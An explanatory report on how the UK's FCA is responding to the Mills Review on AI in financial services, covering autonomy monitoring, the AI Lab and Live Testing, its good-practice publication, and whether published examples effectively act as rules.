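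The Bank and the PRA plan to build on their existing model risk principles. This may improve how each bank checks its models, but it is different from testing how banks would cope with an AI failure. The Treasury came closer to doing what the MPs asked when it designated the main cloud providers, though it has not designated OpenAI or Anthropic. The government also appointed two Financial Services AI Champions to advise the Treasury until 30 September 2026, unless their terms were extended, according to *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*.

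### Recommendation 3: track, clarify and adapt

The Mills Review's third recommendation is that the FCA should monitor how autonomous the AI used by firms becomes, clarify how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply, expect better evidence from firms, and adapt its frameworks if necessary.

The results of the FCA's monitoring depend on what it counts. Suppose an insurer has 60 AI systems, only three of which act without approval. If the FCA counts systems, 5% are at level 5 of the autonomy spectrum. But if those three systems settle 14,000 of the insurer's 20,000 monthly claims, level 5 accounts for 70% of its decisions. The second figure is what matters to customers, and a survey in which firms list their systems would miss it.

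Freshfields (2026) expects the FCA to focus on evidence of whether a firm's governance evolves in step with its use of AI. If the insurer's staff reviewed its AI quarterly when it only drafted letters, the same review would seem inadequate once the AI was paying claims. Caws and Tham (2026), in *What the FCA's Mills review means for financial services*, argue that regulatory expectations will have to change as AI becomes more autonomous. Mills doubts that full autonomy would fit the current framework or be acceptable to the British public.

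Mills expects the FCA to provide clarity regularly through its supervision, enforcement and authorisation work, its Scale-up Unit and its AI Lab. But when a supervisor answers a bank's question, the bank's competitors may never hear the answer. An enforcement notice is public, but it comes late, as the PRA's notice about Carlos Abarca did. A firm needs public guidance before it decides whether to launch an AI system.

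### Recommendation 4: the AI Lab

The AI Lab is the FCA's main way of working with firms before they launch. Its Supercharged Sandbox is for experiments, while AI Live Testing is for systems closer to real use. The Lab also ran the AI Input Zone, an online survey that asked market participants for examples of good and poor practice. Mills wants the FCA to expand the Lab, partly so that FCA staff can assess models themselves.

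The FCA proposed AI Live Testing in April 2025 and received 67 responses from banks, insurers, wealth managers, AI specialists, academics and trade associations. According to Freshfields, respondents strongly supported it as a way to connect principles with practice and reduce the regulatory uncertainty that often stalls AI projects. For instance, a lender could ask whether its plan for handing distressed borrowers to staff was good enough, and change the plan before any borrower used the system.

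The scheme is small, with two planned cohorts of roughly five to ten firms each. The FCA expected to start work with the first in October 2025. According to a guide by Braidwood (2026), published by a company that sells AI compliance services, the second cohort has eight firms, selected in April 2026. The FCA promised an evaluation report at the end of the process, which was to take about 12 months, and repeated the promise in one of its 2026 priorities documents, according to FinTech Global's *FCA targets AI governance and off-channel messaging*. On the original timetable the report was due around October 2026, but there was still no sign of it in early December.

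Eight firms may be too few to reveal a common fault. If one AI deployment in ten has a particular problem, the chance that none of the eight has it is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. With 20 firms, the maximum across the two planned cohorts, the chance falls to about 12%. Firms that volunteer to test their AI in front of their regulator are probably also better prepared than average. The Lab can help its participants a good deal, but the rest of the industry benefits only if the FCA publishes what it learned.

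### The practice publication

The FCA published its promised examples on 19 October 2026, ten weeks before the MPs' deadline. *AI in financial services* (2026), subtitled "good practice and areas for improvement", draws on the FCA's supervision, its discussions with firms and the AI Lab, including AI Live Testing. So the FCA has published some lessons from the Lab without the evaluation report.

LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the publication covers three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The first two match the subjects the MPs had named.

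The FCA found that firms' governance of AI was lagging behind their use of it, with weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, according to Wraight (2026) in *Data Quality for AI Governance*. It also saw a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, as O’Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* says the regulator found failings at more than 200 companies. Prickett (2026), in *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI*, describes the report's examples as a way to help firms focus on what they need to improve.

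Both sides of the argument about new rules can use these findings. The current regimes require oversight, clear accountability and monitoring, so the FCA could criticise firms on all three without an AI rule. But if problems are this widespread, many firms either did not understand what the rules required of their AI or did not expect anyone to check. Better examples would help firms that misunderstood the rules, but would do little to change firms that expected no checks.

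Reactions to the findings were mixed. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone welcomed them as a timely reminder. He added that insurers use AI in many parts of their business and need to adjust their controls to the risks of each. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what the FCA expects. If he is right, the FCA met the MPs' deadline without fully answering their question about senior managers.

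Latham & Watkins says firms have found it hard to apply the existing framework to AI "in new and untested scenarios". Examples can give only limited help with these, because the FCA collects them from what firms have already done. They are likely to be most detailed about drafting tools and customer service assistants, and least detailed about the autonomous systems that worry Mills most.

### What else the FCA published

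The FCA published at least three other pieces on AI between the Review and early December. On 2 September, it posted a page on what firms had told it about the most advanced AI models and cyber security. One topic was "harness engineering", meaning the controls and processes around a model that make its output useful and safe. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) notes that the page introduced no new rules, guidance or regulatory expectations.

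On 19 November, the FCA (2026) launched an online collection of real examples of AI adoption to help firms identify trends and opportunities. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November. It sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA warned that firms must communicate transparently, according to O'Hanlon (2026) in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*.

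In under 12 weeks, the FCA went from stating on one page that it was setting no new expectations to announcing some on another. An expectation isn't a rule, but a bank that ignores one will probably have to explain itself to its supervisor. For a technology company outside the regulatory perimeter, an expectation is closer to a request, because the company has no FCA supervisor.

The FCA is also changing how it supervises firms. Latham & Watkins expects more scrutiny of firms' AI and reports that the FCA is becoming an "agentic regulator". Deloitte thinks supervision could soon feel very different even without AI-specific rules.

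### What firms and customers want

Firms disagree about how much explanation they want. TheCityUK, which represents financial and related professional services, consulted its members and told Mills that they needed clarity on particular uses of AI, especially where supply chains are complex or a technology provider is unregulated. Some members saw value in non-binding, scenario-based examples. Others wanted the FCA to show that there was a clearly defined problem before it clarified anything. They seem to fear that each clarification will become one more thing to comply with.

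Industry reactions in July showed the same tension. Sanders (2026), in *'An essential guiding light for firms'*, found that the industry broadly welcomed the Review, but there were warnings that regulators and firms would need to stay aligned. Andrew Goodwin, who runs the advice firm Truly Independent, calls the Review tangible evidence that the FCA is playing catch-up in *As the regulator plays catch-up, should advisers race towards AI's cutting edge?* (2026). A small advice firm that buys an AI tool now may have to redo the work when the FCA explains how its rules apply, but a firm that waits may fall behind its competitors.

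Customers need proof of what happened to them more than an explanation of the rules. Mills says consumers will need to be able to understand and challenge decisions made with AI, especially when things go wrong. A man might say that his bank's chatbot told him he could leave a fixed-rate account without a charge, but that the bank then took £240. If the bank kept the conversation, the Financial Ombudsman Service could read it and settle the main question in minutes. If the bank kept only a note that the conversation happened, the ombudsman would have to decide whether the man's memory was reliable.

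The FCA could describe a firm that keeps every chatbot conversation as an example of good practice. That would encourage other firms to do the same but wouldn't oblige them to. A general FCA rule requires firms to keep orderly records of their business, but firms could argue about whether this covers every word a chatbot writes. The man's chance of getting his £240 back would then depend on how his bank had interpreted the rule.

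### How much certainty an example gives

To see the difficulty, suppose the FCA praises a bank because its staff review 5% of its AI assistant's conversations with vulnerable customers. Two other firms read this and decide to copy the bank.

The first is a credit union whose assistant has 40 such conversations a week, so a 5% sample is two. If one conversation in ten goes badly, a sample of two has only a 19% chance of including a bad one, so a credit union that follows the example will usually miss the problem. At six minutes per conversation, its staff could review all 40 in four hours.

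The second firm is a large lender with 20,000 such conversations a week. It reviews 1,000 of them, which takes 100 hours. Reviewing a random sample of 200 would take 20 hours and would measure a 10% failure rate to within about four percentage points, compared with about two for the full 1,000. The extra precision might be worth having, but at £25 an hour the additional 80 hours a week cost the lender roughly £100,000 a year.

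The example gave both firms a number without the reasoning they needed. The FCA could have explained that a firm should review enough conversations to notice a serious problem within, say, a fortnight. The credit union would then have known to check nearly every conversation, and the lender could have defended a smaller sample. Guidance that includes the reasoning gives more certainty than a bare example, and it stays useful for longer because it doesn't depend on one bank's circumstances.

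Examples would still leave some uncertainty. They help most at the extremes, since a firm that reviews no conversations can see that it has a problem. But a firm that reviews 50 when the praised bank reviewed 500 has to judge whether the difference matters, and the FCA may judge it differently two years later.

### When an example works like a rule

The lender in this example is legally free to ignore the 5%, but its compliance officer would probably copy the figure, because nobody is likely to criticise her for following a practice the FCA has praised. Latham & Watkins already advises firms to compare their uses of AI with the FCA's examples of good and poor practice and to be ready to show how they meet its expectations. Law360 reports that lawyers expect both supervisory and enforcement action.

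The FCA would still have to prove that a firm broke an actual rule. The law firm WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) describes how the FCA might do so with AI, such as when a system unfairly disadvantages some customers or produces decisions that the firm can't explain. A published example would help the FCA argue that the firm should have known better.

The ombudsman can also give the FCA's examples practical force, although they are not binding. It decides complaints by asking what is fair and reasonable, and it has long taken account of what it considers good industry practice at the time. A customer's lawyer could cite the FCA's publication as evidence of that practice. If the ombudsman agreed and the customer accepted the decision, the firm would have to pay.

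If firms treat an example as a requirement, they lose the consultation and cost estimate that normally come with a rule. If the FCA had proposed a rule requiring every firm to review 5% of conversations with vulnerable customers, the credit union could have pointed out that two reviews a week were useless, and the lender could have shown that 200 were enough. If 50 large lenders copied the example, they would together spend about £5 million a year on reviews whose cost nobody had estimated.

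In June the FCA's head of cross-cutting policy and strategy, Alex Smith, wrote that collaboration with the industry was becoming ever more important, according to FOW (2026). Firms could send in their own examples through the AI Input Zone, but collecting examples is different from asking people to comment on a draft. The survey was for market participants, so a debt charity had less chance to say which practices fail its clients.

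One reasonable defence of the informal route is that the FCA consulted on the Consumer Duty before introducing it, and an example that only applies the Duty adds no new obligation. Another is that informal publications are quick to correct. The FCA last changed its October page on 1 December, six weeks after publication, which would be very fast for a rule. A firm that relies on the page should therefore keep a dated copy, in case it has to show what the FCA was telling firms when the firm made its decision.

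This defence works for examples that illustrate a duty firms already have, but not when the FCA wants every firm to do something specific that the rules don't clearly require. The FCA could reduce the confusion by labelling each example as the minimum the rules require or a better practice that firms may choose, and by publishing drafts for comment for a few weeks. But if it wants every bank to keep its chatbot conversations for six years, it should propose a rule and let the banks, the charities and the ombudsman comment on it.
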